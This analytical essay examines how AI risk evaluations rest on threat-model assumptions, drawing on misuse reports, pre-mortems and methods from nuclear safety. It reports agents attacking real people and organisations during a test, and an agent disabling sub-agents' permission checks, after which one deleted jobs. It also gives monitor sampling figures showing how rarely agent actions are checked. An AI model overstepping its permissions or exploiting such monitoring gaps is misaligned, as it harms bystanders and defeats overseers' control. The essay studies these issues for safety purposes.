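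The two studies of novices published in February 2026 come close to a real example. They used models of the same generation, and the apparent danger shrank when the assumed obstacle changed from information to laboratory work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a less closely matched pair of RAND studies. A 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey concluded that AI models increase the risk of biological weapons, while RAND's 2024 trial had found no significant help with planning. They used different methods and measured different outcomes, and models had improved in between, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

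A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions affect an evaluation's result, but not whether they are true. It also misses assumptions that evaluators don't realize they are making, as does a published list of assumptions. For example, an evaluator could vary the attacker in a cyber test from a beginner to a spy without considering an AI agent that chooses its own target.

### Asking opponents what would move them

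In an adversarial collaboration, a term associated with Daniel Kahneman, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what they would conclude from each result. The Forecasting Research Institute used part of this method when it asked its experts how particular evaluation results in early 2026 would change their risk estimates. If an expert said that a certain score would raise their estimate fivefold, they can't easily dismiss the test once a model gets that score. Experts who wouldn't change their estimate for any score presumably think the bottleneck is something the evaluations don't measure.

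The exercise also showed that experts were underestimating what language models could already do. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore have been about current capabilities, which a test can settle.

Other disagreements are harder to reduce. In 2024 the institute published an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement evidently could not be tested in the next few years.

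Rival teams can also build their own tests. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, has built a benchmark. In the pilot, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, according to West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. A 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely mostly on widely available tools and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

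These specialists mostly worry about existing groups getting better at familiar kinds of attack. The benchmark shows that models will help with some of this. It doesn't refute the companies' priorities, though, because it counts helpful answers, while the companies rank dangers largely by how many people could die. Rival teams can't settle much unless they also agree on what to measure.

### Predictions published before the event

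In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and ask what led to it. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack might happen.

Casper explained some of the thinking to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A major event is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds match those in some AI laws. He expects such an event to involve the biological, chemical or cyber threats that companies and government institutes already worry about, and he expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download,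 or a closed model with poor safeguards.

If the attackers used a closed model with strong safeguards, that last expectation would be wrong. But almost any safeguards will look poor after a successful attack, so someone needs to decide beforehand which ones count as strong. Investigators may also find it easier to confirm that attackers used a closed model, because the company can search its usage records, while a model running on an attacker's own computer may leave no trace that others can find.

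An AI-enabled attack could also fall outside the predictions. If a chatbot helped someone plan a bombing that killed 60 people, it wouldn't refute any of the nine predictions, which concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but it would suggest that they had focused on the wrong kinds of attack. Juelich, who co-wrote the predictions, also takes conventional attacks seriously. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid.

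Whether a prediction is judged correct can depend on its wording. The State of AI report for 2025 predicted a security incident severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. The UN Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI that September, so without the word "urgently", a routine meeting might have counted as fulfilling the prediction.

Predicting how an attack will happen doesn't establish how likely it is, and the prediction remains untested until the attack occurs. Vivid scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn of the perils of using fictional scenarios to predict what new technologies will do. One remedy is to price the scenario. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government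 has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. To set a price, insurers must commit to a likelihood and an amount of damage, but both estimates still depend on the scenario they were given.

### Comparing the tests with real misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which described five biological cases, covers seven areas of harm. Existing capability tests anticipated cyber operations and biological misuse best. Influence operations fit the manipulation categories used by Google DeepMind and the European Code of Practice, and some persuasion tests cover fraud indirectly. None of the company lists compared earlier has a category for surveillance or conventional weapons. Capability tests aren't designed to detect the seventh area, distillation, in which someone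 trains another model on Claude's answers.

These gaps don't prove that companies chose the wrong tests, because the companies were testing for catastrophic risks and most of this misuse was smaller in scale. The cyber cases are more informative because readers can compare the assumptions behind the tests with what attackers did.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products couldn't detect it. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

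Anthropic concludes that AI poses a greater risk by helping attackers work faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack than by finding ways to exploit software flaws, which commentators focus on. This is evidence against a threat model in which writing exploits is the only bottleneck, and it fits better with cyber ranges, which test a long series of steps. In these cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, so the threat model of AI as a tool describes them well.

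In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration, roughly how well attackers coordinate their AI tools, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. An evaluator who ranks attackers by skill alone may therefore misjudge which ones pose the most risk.

But Anthropic could report only the misuse it had caught. Suppose a company catches half of the people who use its model to write malware and 1 per cent of those who use it for romance scams. If it records 50 malware writers and 10 scammers, the real numbers are about 100 and 1,000. If the company responded by watching for malware even more closely, its records would become more misleading.

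An empty record can be weak evidence that no misuse occurred, as Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure shows. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that disabled the biological filters on contractors' traffic also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is better evidence than the missing flags because the search could have found misuse.

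Researchers can also look for misuse without relying on a company's monitoring. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, who told her they had begun using AI years earlier. Former fighters may exaggerate or misremember, but their accounts don't depend on whether an AI company noticed their AI use.

### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the commentary on the risk report, the main reason was the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which agents attacked real people and organisations. *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026) reports that the institute saw the incident as "a shift in the risk landscape".

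The incidents did not fit neatly into Anthropic's threat model, because none of its eight pathways describes an agent attacking strangers to finish an exercise. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it had become less certain of them, so it chose the higher rating as a precaution. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK test.

This was a sensible response, because a threat model that has missed one risk should be trusted less as a whole, even if no other mistake has been found. The incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to doubt that it would notice misconduct. According to the commentary, its monitor sampled only 0.2 per cent of the class of traffic in which they happened. If the sampling was random, an agent could have made about 346 separate requests before the monitor had an even chance of checking at least one.

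Anthropic also revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". In both cases it changed its view after something went wrong, which is a good sign. But as thezvi points out, the ratings have no strict definitions, and he would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Without a probability for each rating, outsiders can't tell how much the incidents changed Anthropic's view, or how many more it would take to raise a rating again.

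### Looking for behaviour nobody listed

Evaluators can also review what models do and look for anything strange, without deciding in advance what to expect. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents partly does this. It checks for deception, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to the eight pathways. thezvi suggests adding anything the monitor can't interpret, since a puzzling result may be the first sign of a problem nobody has named.

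Without such a search, people may discover the behaviour only through the damage it causes. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against.

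An open-ended search still needs a judgement about what is alarming, partly because nobody can read everything. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 records of agents' actions a week. If a monitor flagged 1 per cent of a million records as strange, reading the flagged records would take them nearly four years. Anthropic therefore uses a second automated stage to pick out the most concerning ones. That stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Deciding which records are most concerning requires some idea of what harm would look like, so the search still depends on a threat model.

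Reading a few records at random would avoid some of this bias, but it finds only fairly common behaviour. Staff who read ten a week would come across a one-in-a-thousand behaviour about once every two years. They would also have to recognise it. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't treat it as an emergency.

### Lessons from nuclear safety and intelligence

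Nuclear engineers also have few catastrophes to learn from. In probabilistic risk assessment, they break a possible meltdown into a sequence of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake, many of which happen often enough that engineers can count them. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that small leaks and human errors could contribute more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Four years later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

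American nuclear regulators also learn from near misses at plants by estimating the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given the safety systems that had already failed. AI evaluators could do the same for the incidents of summer 2026 by asking what else would have had to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow. This would be harder for them because engineers have a plan of the plant and know which barriers remain, whereas evaluators would have to rely on a threat model to list them. Even with good plans, people can treat linked failures as independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at once.

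In the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA, intelligence analysts list the possible hypotheses and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well can't help them choose. For example, a capable model would be expected to score high on a virology troubleshooting test whether attackers lack information or laboratory skill, so a high score can't show which of these holds attackers back.

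The method is meant to stop analysts from considering only their favourite explanation. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), some American officials before 11 September 2001 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat from al-Qaeda. Immediately after the attacks, senior officials including Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, pushed for strikes on countries such as Iraq. Comparing hypotheses side by side might have made such strikes harder to justify, but the method's record is not strong. In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it could make analysts' judgements less consistent.
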